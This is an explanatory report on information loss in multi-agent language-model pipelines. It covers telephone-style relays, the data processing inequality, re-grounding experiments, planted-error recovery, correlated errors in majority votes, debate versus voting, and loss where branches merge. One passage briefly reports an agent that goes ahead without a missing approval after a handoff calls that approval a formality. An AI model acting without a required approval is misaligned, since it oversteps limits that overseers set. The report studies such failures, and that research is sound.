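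Three hops later, the wrong name remained in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. In the unaltered copies, the true name remained in 86% to 100%. There was no sign that the true name was more likely to survive, and the agents had no way to tell which name was correct, since nothing else in the message indicated who owned the task. A wrong total next to its correct items would be a different test, because an agent could notice the conflict.

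The false name caused no detectable loss among the other eleven facts, but the test could not rule out a loss of up to 13 points in free prose or 10 points in labelled lines. Little else depends on an owner's name. A wrong charging limit could do more harm, because a later agent might use it to work out how many chargers to buy.

Zeng did not repeat this test with the strong relay. That relay preserved nearly everything it received, so it would probably have preserved the false name too. A more capable relay introduces fewer errors, but it doesn't protect against errors already in the original message.

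### Does the fidelity come from the instruction?

Zeng's agents were all told to pass on the complete message. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations in which language models stand in for human groups, argues that many reported behaviours come from the researchers' prompts. This objection applies to designs like Zeng's, and one of the paper's examples is a rumour chain.

In the original experiment, reported in *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) passed short stories along 15 agents. They scored how similar the messages were in meaning to the original story and counted any score below 0.74 as distortion. By this measure, GPT-3.5 distorted the message in 76% of cases and GPT-4 in none. Human judges found changed information in 46% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 10% for GPT-4.

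The prompt had asked agents to be as accurate as possible. For the audit, researchers ran 100 chains with that phrase, 100 without it, and 100 that told agents to be as inaccurate as possible. Without the phrase, similarity to the original fell by an extra 0.011 per hop, or about 0.16 over 15 hops. They found no significant difference between the chains without the phrase and the deliberately inaccurate ones, but the estimate was too imprecise to show that the two were equal. They concluded that the reported fidelity came from the prompt.

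The audit's re-run used only GPT-3.5, which had distorted most of the messages even when asked to be accurate. It did not test whether GPT-4, the model with high fidelity, needed that instruction. The re-run shows that the instruction slowed drift in an old model, which agrees with Mohamed and colleagues' results on stricter prompts.

Zeng's results partly answer the objection. The strong relay kept nearly every fact even though the agents that wrote free prose were not instructed to be exact. But they did have to pass on the complete handoff, and a relay without that requirement can behave very differently.

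*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) tested a chain in which Gemini 3.0 Flash was asked to share "the important parts" of a message with the next agent. The original message was an invented 195-word news article about a library renovation, with 26 tracked details. After 100 hops, an average of 8.8 details remained and the text had shrunk to about 50 words. Most of the loss occurred in the first 20 hops, after which the message barely changed.

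The name of the city survived in every chain. Half of the claims and half of the hedges, such as "likely to increase", were lost after one hop, and half of the percentages, quotations and durations were lost within three hops. Chain length therefore can't fully explain why these chains lost more than Zeng's relays, which kept nearly all their facts after six hops. The models and texts also differed, so a clean test would change only the instruction.

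Still, both models were most likely following their instructions, and Gemini shortened the text because the prompt gave it a choice. An instruction to be accurate would spoil a simulation of how people spread rumours, but it is an easy addition to a developer's design. Zeng's 97.3% is not a reliable forecast for a workflow whose prompts ask each agent to "summarize the key points".

What disappears under such a prompt also depends on what else is in the message. When Ghafouri and Ferrara passed on an environmental argument for denser housing by itself, 34% of its key ideas survived 100 hops. When they passed it on with three other arguments, 14% did. Differences in tone also shrank. Ten texts about artificial sweeteners initially ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain, but nearly all of that range was gone after 100 hops, as tentative texts became firmer and overconfident ones milder.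 This convergence resembles the attractors that Perez and colleagues had found in older models.

Such changes are hard to undo further down the chain. At the end of each chain, Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to write up the message for a human reader, and almost none of the lost details came back. Counting the details that survive can also miss that some have been weakened. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a handoff that still mentions a missing approval but calls it a formality, and the next agent then goes ahead without the approval.

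### When every message has to be short

Agents can't always pass on everything, because long histories cost money and eventually exceed a model's context window. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) tested six models, including OpenAI's gpt-6-astra, on 56 small text games with hidden rules. Each agent played once, with a note of at most 300 characters from its predecessor, and then wrote a new note for its successor. The setup shows how a tight limit affects what gets through, though it is not a pure relay because agents also learn from their own game.

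The 300-character limit left enough room for the rules, since every model scored at least 4.6 out of 5 when given a note of that length written by the games' designers. In chains of eight agents, however, a rule that was right in one note was still right in the next only 87% to 89% of the time for the two strongest models. At 88% per handoff, a rule would have a 41% chance of staying right through all seven handoffs. False rules persisted less often. The next agent repeated them in 49% to 60% of cases and corrected them in 16% to 20%, perhaps because its own game gave it evidence that the agents in Zeng's relays never had.

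To find the source of the loss, Liu compared the chains with a single agent that played all eight times and kept its whole history, focusing on the ten games in which a model's chain fell furthest behind that agent. On these games, gpt-6.1-sol scored 1.65 when each agent wrote its note from the previous note and its own game. The score rose to 3.47 when the writer could also read the full record of all earlier games, even though the note did not get longer. Agents that received the record itself instead of a note scored 4.29, about the same as the single agent (4.24). Handing the work to a new agent therefore caused no measurable loss. Compressing the record once lowered the score by about 0.8 points, and summarizing earlier summaries lowered it by another 1.8.

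Liu picked these games for their large losses, so they overstate the usual loss. Over all 56 games, the chain scored 0.64 points below the single agent, and access to the full record recovered 0.39 of those points. Better instructions helped little in these games, unlike in the relays where agents only had to copy a message. Asking gpt-6.1-sol to revise the old note, or to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, barely changed its score on the ten hardest-hit games. Allowing notes of 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, probably because a longer note has room for observations whose meaning only becomes clear to a later agent.

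## Why do pipelines lose accuracy at their handoffs, and can later stages recover?

The relays in the telephone games only restated a message, and strong models lose almost nothing when they have to pass on everything. In most working chains, each agent does part of the job. For example, one picks out the relevant facts, the next plans a calculation and a third carries it out. An agent that has to extract, analyse or summarize leaves information out by design, and it has to predict what the next agent will need.

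### What a later stage can know

In a strict pipeline, where each later stage sees only its predecessor's message, a stage can't know any fact about the task that the message omits, however capable the model is. Information theory has an exact version of this argument, the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *M*₀ the source file, and *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on the messages that successive agents write. If each message depends only on the one before it, then

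*I*(*Y*; *M*₀) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*₁) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*₂) ≥ …

Here *I*(*Y*; *M*) is the mutual information, the average number of bits by which reading *M* reduces uncertainty about *Y*.

Suppose the bus depot's charging limit is equally likely to be 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 or 20. The source file gives the number, so a reader can be right every time. If the researcher reports only whether the limit is below 14, four values remain possible and the best guess is right 25% of the time. If the analyst shortens this to "charging is limited", all eight values are possible again and the best guess is right 12.5% of the time. The researcher's message lost two bits of information and the analyst's lost the remaining one, and the editor cannot recover them by reasoning.

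*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves several results of this kind. If the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, the losses at successive handoffs add up exactly, as the bits do in the example. A group of agents connected without loops can't do better than an ideal decision-maker who sees all the same sources. An agent can raise the limit on accuracy by running a test or looking something up, but not by rereading the same message.

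These limits apply to ideal readers, but real models don't make full use of what they read. In an October 2026 revision, Ao and colleagues therefore split the risk of failure into the risk that would remain if an agent used its information perfectly and the excess that comes from using it badly. A reviewer without any new information can still reduce the excess, for instance by catching an arithmetic error. The inequality also allows long chains that lose no information. In the million-move puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues solved, every agent received the strategy and the current position, which were all it needed.

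### A fall from 90.7% to 22.5%

In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, Ao and colleagues tested agents on 200 four-option questions from MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge. A single gpt-4.1-mini agent answered 90.7% correctly, while chains of two, three and five agents scored 41.2%, 43.5% and 22.5%. With the reasoning model o4-mini, accuracy fell from 89.9% for one agent to 37.0% for three.

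Nearly three quarters of the drop had already occurred with two agents, and a third agent made it no worse. Compounding errors would not produce this pattern, and they would let five stages that each succeed 90.7% of the time all succeed only 61% of the time.

A simpler explanation is that the prompts told the first agent to write two or three paragraphs about what the question was asking, without answering it. Later agents never saw the question or its options, but the last one still had to choose a letter. Unless the first agent copied out all four options with their letters, the last one had little to go on, and random guessing scores 25%. The experiment shows how much accuracy a chain loses when it discards the question, not how much five agents would lose in an ordinary workflow.

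In another version, the first agent passed on a probability for each of the four options, and the last stage picked the option with the highest probability. With three stages and 50 questions, this scored 75.2%, compared with 58.1% when agents passed on prose. Ao and colleagues attribute the difference to the format, but a set of probabilities is already an answer, so this version also removed the ban on answering.

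Their tests of outside information fit the theory better. On questions about 200 invented entities, a lookup tool raised a single agent's accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7%. On MMLU, where the model already knew most of the answers, searching Wikipedia didn't help.

### A word problem that loses its meaning

*The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss with instructions that a developer might write. In one of its pipelines, the first agent has to list "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked", and the next has to output only the expressions to compute.

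Suppose the problem is to find the total number of buses when the north depot has 12 more than the east depot, the east depot has twice as many as the south depot, and the south depot has 9. The answer is 30 + 18 + 9 = 57.

The first agent could follow its instruction and write "Quantities: 12, 2, 9. Asked: the total number of buses at the three depots." The second agent might turn this into 12 + 2 + 9, and a third would compute 23. The arithmetic is right and every message is well formed, so a check of any single stage would probably find nothing wrong.

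The same list also fits a problem in which the north depot has 12 *fewer* buses than the east depot, and the answer to that problem is 33. Since both problems produce the same message but have different answers, no later agent can be right about both.

The developer can fix this by changing the instruction to also ask for "every relationship stated between them". The list then becomes north = east + 12, east = 2 × south, south = 9, and the second agent can work out the total. Alternatively, the developer can re-ground the second agent by giving it the original problem along with the list.

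### How much accuracy does a handoff cost?

Bu and colleagues ran the same stages with the same prompts twice, once as a strict pipeline and once with every later stage re-grounded. They call the difference in accuracy the decomposition tax. They tested 21 open-weight models with 1 to 24 billion parameters on 200 problems each from GSM-Hard (school word problems with awkward numbers) and MATH-500 (competition problems). They left out MMLU because a condensed message drops the answer options, which the last stage needs to choose a letter.

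| Model (MATH-500, four stages) | Strict pipeline | Re-grounded pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 79.5% |
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

The 40.5 points that gemma-3-12B lost were the largest tax in 118 main comparisons. The average tax was 15.2 points in pipelines whose first stage condensed the problem and 3.9 points in pipelines whose first stage restated it. With four stages, 17 of the 20 models lost clearly more than nothing on the competition problems, and 16 did on the school word problems.

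Where a single call beat the strict pipeline by more than five points, re-grounding recovered a median of 63% of the gap. For gemma-4-12B and gpt-oss-20B, it recovered almost 90%. But even the re-grounded four-stage pipeline beat a single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons, so a developer who could use one call had little reason to build a pipeline for these problems.

Re-grounding also makes prompts longer, which might itself improve accuracy. To test this, Bu and colleagues gave three models a placebo on GSM-Hard, a copy of the problem with every word, or all but one, blanked out. It added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem but lowered accuracy by one point or less. Showing half of the words recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, and showing three quarters recovered between 15% and 40% of it, possibly because a missing "more than" or "twice" can make the whole problem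 unsolvable. The researchers did not run the placebo on MATH-500, where the largest losses occurred, or let the strict pipeline spend the same number of extra tokens on more reasoning.

The size of the tax depended heavily on what one stage had to write. In a three-stage pipeline on MATH-500, Bu and colleagues changed only that instruction and measured these losses for gemma-3-12B:

| What the agent has to pass on | As prose | As a list |
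|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 points | 7.0 points |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 points | 36.5 points |

Leaving out the relationships lowered accuracy by 7 points when the handoff was in prose, and switching from prose to a list lowered it by 2.5 points when the relationships were included. Doing both lowered it by 32 points, far more than the sum. In prose, it is hard to restate "the north depot has 12 more buses" without the relationship, but in a list it is easy to write just "12". Adding the clause about relationships to the list instruction reduced the accuracy loss for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard.

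Some of this may occur because the instruction doesn't suit the problems. Many MATH-500 problems depend on a function or a geometric figure, which a list of "numerical quantities" can easily miss. Rewording the three-stage pipeline without mathematical vocabulary reduced the accuracy loss from the condensed list by 11.5 to 35 points for each of the seven models that had one. The same rewording made little difference to the four-stage pipeline, where four of five models still lost accuracy.

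### Which stage should see the problem again?

If only one stage can see the original problem again, an early stage isn't always the best choice, even though everything later depends on it. Bu and colleagues tested this with a pipeline in which the first agent restates the problem in full, the second condenses it, and the third solves it. Showing the problem to the second agent doesn't help much, because that agent already has a good restatement and its instructions still tell it to write a condensed list. The third agent is the one that lacks information, since it has to work from that list.

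For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, re-grounding every later stage raised accuracy by 25 points. Re-grounding only the solver raised it by 23.5 points, while re-grounding only the agent that condensed the problem lowered it by 2.5. Re-grounding the solver worked better than re-grounding the condensing agent for all seven models on both MATH-500 and GSM-Hard. Re-grounding the condensing agent was slightly worse than doing nothing for all seven models on MATH-500, but for only three on GSM-Hard. With the loss moved to the first handoff, both remaining agents came after it, and re-grounding either one helped about equally.

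They also had a more ambitious rule for predicting which stages would need the problem. Under this rule, a stage loses accuracy only if it receives a condensed message *and* must output an expression immediately. A stage allowed to reason step by step should be able to reconstruct what it needs. Before running two new pipelines, they sealed seven predictions and a criterion for rejecting the rule. Four could distinguish it from a simpler rule based only on the message. Three of those failed, and the fourth could not be scored.

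One of the new pipelines contained two equally condensed handoffs. For gemma-3-12B, re-grounding the agent that had to output an expression immediately added 9 points, whereas re-grounding the solver, which could reason step by step, added 46. The solver also gained more with each of the other three models. This is the opposite of what the rule predicts, but it fits the data processing inequality, since reasoning can't restore a relationship missing from the message. Perhaps the stage that does most of the reasoning needs the problem most. But the solver was also the agent allowed to reason step by step, so the test can't separate the two explanations. A developer would have to re-ground one stage at a time and measure the result.

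### Recovering from a planted error

A handoff can also contain false information, in which case the next agent has to notice the error as well as work out the right value. *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with four open-weight models on 120 GSM-Hard problems, with the models' thinking mode switched off. In the paper, re-derivability is the extent to which a stage can rebuild the information it needs from the original problem.

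The main pipeline had four agents, which extracted the quantities, set up the calculation, computed it and formatted the answer. The researchers added a bogus step and a wrong final value to the first agent's output. They then showed the original problem to none, one, two or three of the later agents, beginning with the one that received the false message. For Qwen3-14B, the results were:

| Later agents that see the problem | Accuracy with the planted error | Accuracy without it | Tokens per problem with the error |
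|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.8% | 56.7% | 918 |
| 1 | 53.3% | 70.0% | 977 |
| 2 | 60.0% | 86.7% | 1,066 |
| 3 | 60.0% | 86.7% | 1,133 |

When the error was present, the first re-grounded agent accounted for 83% of the total gain, with about 7% more tokens. Its share of the gain was 96% for Qwen3-8B, 87% for Phi-4 and just over half for Llama-3.1-8B.

Re-grounding a second Qwen3-14B agent added about 7 points of accuracy with the error and 17 points without it, for 88 more tokens, while re-grounding a third did not help. Bu and colleagues conclude that re-grounding more than one agent gains nothing. That is true of their main measure, the ratio of accuracy with the error to accuracy without it, because re-grounding the second agent raised both.

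The table also shows that re-grounding repairs both damage from the error and losses from the handoffs themselves. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 39 points with the error and by 30 points without it, so much of the benefit may have come from restoring what the handoffs would have lost anyway. Phi-4 also gained 39 points with the error but lost one point without it, so its gain reflects recovery from the error.

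To check that the content of the problem mattered and not just its length, the researchers again replaced words with blanks. For all four models, the prompts with every word blank were within 10% of the length of the fully visible ones. Qwen3-14B reached 22% of the accuracy of the error-free, re-grounded pipeline with every word blank, and 27%, 43%, 56% and 69% with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the words visible. Showing half of the words gave nearly half of the recovery for three of the four models, although it had given almost none in the error-free pipelines of *The Decomposition Tax*. Perhaps part of a problem is often enough to reveal that a value is wrong, even where it isn't enough to replace a missing relationship. The two studies also used mostly different models, which may explain some of the difference.

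A model that has access to the problem may still rely too much on a bad message. With all three later agents re-grounded, Bu and colleagues replaced the false message with meaningless filler of the same length. Phi-4's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 82.5%, so the false message had been doing harm even though every agent that read it also had the problem. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 40.8%, which suggests that the rest of the message was still useful to this model.

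Passing on the whole conversation does not replace passing on the original problem. When each agent could read all earlier outputs but not the problem, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 78.3% without the error but stayed at about 22% with it, because those outputs also contained the false value.

Many errors arise in the first stage. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025), most unrecoverable failures began with a flawed plan from the first agent. GPT-4o's plans were wrong for 28.6% of questions from LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. But a late error can do more harm than an early one. When Bu and colleagues planted their error at the first, second, third or fourth stage of the strict pipeline, Qwen3-14B scored 20.8%, 20.0%, 32.5% and 1.7%, respectively. The score was lowest for the last stage because no later agent could correct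 the error.

### How far do these losses generalize?

Both sets of experiments used small models and hand-written stages. Few developers would choose such strict handoffs on purpose. Bu and colleagues note that the popular frameworks AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev all pass on more than the previous message by default. A strict handoff is more likely when the context window is nearly full or when a developer deliberately separates the agents' roles.

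The accuracy lost at handoffs also seems to be smaller outside mathematics. Bu and colleagues found a smaller loss on LastLetter, a puzzle about the last letters of words, than on MATH-500 in all four comparisons they could make, though these covered only two models. In one pipeline using Qwen2.5-7B, the loss was 27 points on MATH-500 and 7.5 on LastLetter. They also note that Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured a similar loss in 2023 with a model from the Claude family. Its average accuracy on four question-answering tasks fell by 3.8 points when it answered subquestions in separate contexts instead of one. That study also changed the number of calls, so the drop may not be due to the missing context alone.

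Re-grounding works less well on some tasks. Bu and colleagues planted their error in six kinds of non-mathematical reasoning problem. In logical deduction, re-grounding all later stages raised Phi-4's accuracy from 30% to 92.5%. In grid navigation, where the model has to keep track of a position, it raised accuracy only from 3.3% to 5.8%, even though all the necessary information was available again. Phi-4 solved every grid navigation problem when there was no error.

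### When a later stage notices an error but can't fix it

Developers often add an agent to check the others' work. Bu and colleagues tested such an inspector on the pipeline with the planted error. When the inspector couldn't see the original problem, it changed no results for either Qwen model. In pipelines without an error, it lowered accuracy by 19 points for Phi-4 and 13 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

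The inspector raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 20.8% to 81.7% when it had access to the problem, but a single call to the same model scored 83.3%. The two scores were also close for Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, though the inspector was 10 points behind for Llama-3.1-8B. The inspector was most likely solving the problem again. This would make it a good safeguard for tasks that one agent can do alone, but those tasks least need a pipeline.

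*Detection Without Correction* (2026) divides a later agent's repair of a wrong answer into two steps, rejecting the answer and then producing a correct one. If the agent rejects a wrong answer with probability *d*, and its replacement is wrong with probability *m*, the chance of a repair is *d*(1 − *m*). Across four model families and four benchmarks, *d* varied by more than a factor of ten and *m* ranged from 53% to 94%, so an agent that changed a wrong answer usually replaced it with another wrong one. This may be partly because questions that one model gets wrong are often hard for the next one too.

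In the earlier calculation, a chain whose steps each repaired 20% of wrong results levelled off at a 20% failure rate. With *m* at 53%, an agent would have to reject 43% of wrong answers to repair 20% of them. With *m* at 94%, only 6% of its replacements would be correct, so it could not repair 20% even by rejecting every wrong answer.

*Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) reports an extreme case outside mathematics. GLM-5.2 processed 60 consumer-complaint cases through decision, audit and escalation stages. Each case had a clean version and three damaged ones, in which the evidence was compressed, partly missing or contradictory. Among well-formed outputs, the audit stage flagged every damaged case, but the escalation stage recovered none of them. Damaged cases produced well-formed outputs at least as often as clean ones, so a format check would not have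 revealed the problem. The scores came from a single run and relied on labels in the model's own outputs, so the perfect detection rate in particular needs an independent check.

The failure to recover is less surprising, because the escalation stage can't reconstruct missing evidence from an accurate warning that it is missing. It would need access to the original file, or permission to stop and ask for it.

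## Do parallel branches cancel errors or lose information?

A chain gives each fact a single route to the last agent, so one bad handoff can lose it permanently. Developers can also run agents side by side and combine their outputs. In the bus project, five agents might answer the same question, such as whether the depot can charge the planned fleet overnight, and the system would choose the majority answer. If one agent misreads the source file, the other four outvote it. But if one branch studies costs and the other studies passengers, neither can correct the other, and the editor has to fit both sets of findings into one report.

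### How much a majority vote can gain

Suppose an odd number *n* of agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability *p*. The majority is right with probability

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* agents out of *n*. If five agents are each right 80% of the time, all five are right in 32.8% of cases, exactly four in 41.0% and exactly three in 20.5%. That adds up to 94%, so voting cuts the error rate from 20% to 6%. Eleven such agents would reach 99%.

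Weaker agents need many more votes. Niu and colleagues use the same formula to calculate how many neighbours an agent should listen to. If each opinion is right 65% of the time, an agent needs 17 independent opinions, its own included, to reach 90% accuracy. In their model, each extra link also gives false statements another route, so an agent needs enough links to be accurate but few enough to limit the spread of errors.

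These figures assume that the agents make errors independently. Suppose instead that half the time an ambiguous sentence in the source file leads all five agents to the same reading. In those cases the vote is no more accurate than a single agent, which is right 80% of the time. In the other half the agents are independent, and the majority is right 94% of the time. Overall, the vote is right 87% of the time, which is half the original gain. Adding more agents helps little, because even an unlimited number would reach only 90%.

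The same limit appears in more general models. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) puts the variance in the share of correct votes from question to question at *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N*, where *N* is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' results. The variance approaches zero as *N* grows if ρ = 0, but otherwise it never falls below *p*(1 − *p*)ρ. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that the error rate of the vote also has a floor. In its model, whether an agent errs depends on an underlying score that combines a shared factor and an individual one. For agents with 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the floor is about 12%.

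### How often do models make the same mistake?

Using models from different companies should reduce shared errors, but many remain. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same developer agreed more often on their mistakes, and so did more accurate models. Replacing weak agents with strong ones therefore improves each vote but can make the votes less independent.

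Wrong answers do more harm to a vote when agents agree on them. If two of five agents are right, the right answer wins a plurality vote when the other three each choose a different wrong option, but loses when all three choose the same one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used the correlation between models' errors to estimate how many independent votes a panel was worth. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models at that correlation could not raise the total above 2.6.

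A panel of nine model judges scored 72.0%, while its best member scored 71.8% alone. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have scored about 94% as a panel. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one.

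A developer who doesn't know which model is best still gains from a panel like this one, since its average member scored only 67.5%. Kohli also drew a third of the questions from the group on which people disagreed most, and models may share a defensible minority reading of those. But disagreement among people explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 14% with a finer adjustment.

The same problem appears on questions with firmer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Voting corrects random slips, like those in Meyerson and colleagues' million-move puzzle, much more easily than shared misconceptions.

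### Does discussion beat a vote?

In a debate, agents first answer independently, then read other agents' answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. The system usually takes a vote at the end, so any benefit could come from the discussion or from the vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the two by also counting the votes before any discussion, using five agents on seven benchmarks ranging from arithmetic to medical questions.

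| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Fully connected debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Fully connected debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Debate with fewer links, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Star, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting had the highest average for both models, although two rounds of debate require three times as many answers. Much of voting's lead with Qwen came from the simple arithmetic benchmark, where voting scored 99% and two-round debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, Qwen scored about 73% with either voting or fully connected debate. With Llama, voting still led by 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded. On two benchmarks with the larger Qwen2.5-32B, voting and two rounds of fully connected debate scored within half a point of each other.

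Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model of how agents update their beliefs. An agent's belief is like an urn with, for example, eight balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random, so it is right 80% of the time. It then sees the answer of another agent with the same belief and adds a ball for that answer. With probability 0.8 the share of right balls rises to 9/11, and with probability 0.2 it falls to 8/11. On average it stays at exactly 80%. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

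The proof assumes that agents only count each other's answers. An agent that could check a colleague's reasoning would adopt right answers more readily than wrong ones, so its belief would tend to improve. But in the experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. Discussion can therefore make the final vote worse. If five agents stay at 80% accuracy on average but all come to agree, the majority vote is right 80% of the time, instead of the 94% expected if they had answered independently.

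When the researchers used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning a right answer, Qwen's average rose to 83% after five rounds. A real system has no answer key, so they also had agents keep any answer that matched the majority. With two rounds of debate, this reached 76%, slightly below the plain vote. Debate seems to need an outside way to recognize right answers to do much better than voting.

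The earlier *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) found an advantage for debate when six GPT-3.5 agents worked on 100 algebra problems and 100 school word problems. Fully connected debate scored 64% on algebra and 84.5% on word problems, while a vote over separately sampled answers scored 60% and 80%. For these tasks the researchers lowered the temperature to 0.25, which makes first answers more alike and may have reduced the benefit of voting. That can't be the whole explanation, because debate also beat voting on visual mathematics with GPT-4o at the default temperature, by 58.2% to 53.0%.

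Their main finding was that agents didn't need to read every other agent. When each agent read only its two neighbours in a ring, accuracy was 66% on algebra and 84.5% on the word problems, and the agents used more than 40% fewer input tokens. Accuracy didn't rise or fall steadily with the number of links, and with so few questions the small differences between graphs mean little.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, tested whether choosing links more carefully would help. Eight GPT-4o-mini agents each read the output of two others per round on five benchmarks. After 14 rounds, agents that kept the same neighbours averaged 76.3%, agents that got two random partners each round 76.9%, and a system that had learned which links to use 76.3%. Stopping the random version after round three, which allowed two rounds of revision, gave 77.3% and used 78% fewer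 tokens.

They repeated part of the test with three other models. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest, ending early raised the average over three benchmarks from 79.3% to 82.0%. GPT-4.1 was an exception, since its score on school word problems fell from 96.0% to 91.3%. For most of these models, the long debates cost several times as much without improving accuracy. But the test compared short debates with long ones, so it doesn't show whether two rounds of revision are better than a plain vote.

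### Do larger networks keep improving?

Agents can also revise each other's drafts instead of voting on an answer. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) introduced MacNet, a system that puts a GPT-3.5 agent at each point of a graph without loops and a critic on each link. The critic suggests changes, the next agent revises the draft, and only the revised draft moves on. The researchers scaled the graphs from one point to 64. When every pair of points is linked, the largest graph has 2,016 critics in addition to the 64 agents at its points.

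Average quality rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. The researchers suggest about 16 points as a reasonable size. A majority vote with the same number of model calls gained only 0.9% and stopped improving at about eight agents. But drafts from 16 points were about 7.5 times as long as drafts from one, and some quality measures favour longer texts, so part of the improvement may reflect length.

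The best graph also depended on the task. In networks of about four nodes, randomly linked graphs had the highest average score, ahead of fully connected graphs and chains. On MMLU, a chain scored 66%, while a layered graph scored 28%, barely better than guessing. On HumanEval, a programming test, a single agent that reasoned step by step scored 61%, and none of the six kinds of graph scored above 56%.

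Larger groups can also fail more often. *AgentsNet* (2025) gave networks of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents coordination problems, such as choosing colours so that no two neighbours have the same one. Success fell steadily as the networks grew from 20 to 100 agents, and was close to zero on every task at 100. Each new agent in such a problem adds another choice that has to be right, much like another step in *p*ⁿ, whereas a new agent in a vote or a round of revision adds another chance to correct existing errors. This difference may be one reason why *Cognitive Cells* (2026) describes the evidence on the effect of scale as mixed.

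The MacNet experiments also gave early evidence that merging branches can cause problems. Graphs that branched outward did substantially better than the same graphs with their links reversed so that the branches came together. The researchers suggest that combining several drafts into one is harder than developing one draft in several directions.

### What disappears where branches merge?

Mazumder and colleagues measured this loss directly with their marked strings. The table shows the depth the string reached as a share of the maximum, and the share of hops where a string appeared in the sender's output but not in the receiver's.

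| Model | Depth: chain | Depth: branching tree | Depth: merging branches | Depth: fully connected | Lost per hop: chain | Lost per hop: merging branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 mini | 76% | 77% | 49% | 100% | 16% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 76% | 64% | 100% | 8% | 27% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 97% | 91% | 82% | 100% | 3% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 49% | 21% | 100% | 40% | 65% |

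GPT 4.1 mini also reached 96% in irregular graphs with loops or cross-links. These high scores don't mean that the agents handled information better. In a fully connected group, every agent is one hop from the source, and the score counts only the deepest point the string reaches, so one agent that repeats it can be enough for 100%. Even Llama got a perfect score in the fully connected group, although it lost the string at 40% of hops in a chain.

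Graphs with merging branches had the lowest score for every model. They lost 1.6 to 5.0 times as much per hop as chains did. Qwen, which lost the least overall, had the largest ratio, and Llama, which lost the most, had the smallest. These rates cover all hops in the merging graphs, including any that lead to an agent with only one sender, so they don't isolate the effect of merging.

To find out where the string was lost, the researchers read the records of all 90 runs in which it had not reached the end of a merging graph. In 47 of them, only about half, the merging agent dropped the string, which was in at least one message it received but not in its output. In another 22, the string disappeared before the merge, almost always because the agent that started with it never wrote it down. In the remaining 21, it survived the merge and a later agent dropped it.

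One of the 47 cases involved a plan for a data system. One of three agents wrote that the system must keep raw data for 97 days and disguise personal details. The merging agent wrote a plausible plan about data collection, cloud hosting and processor load, but left out both rules. In another case, the merging agent left out a rule that was labelled a "Critical Security Constraint" in one of the two messages it received.

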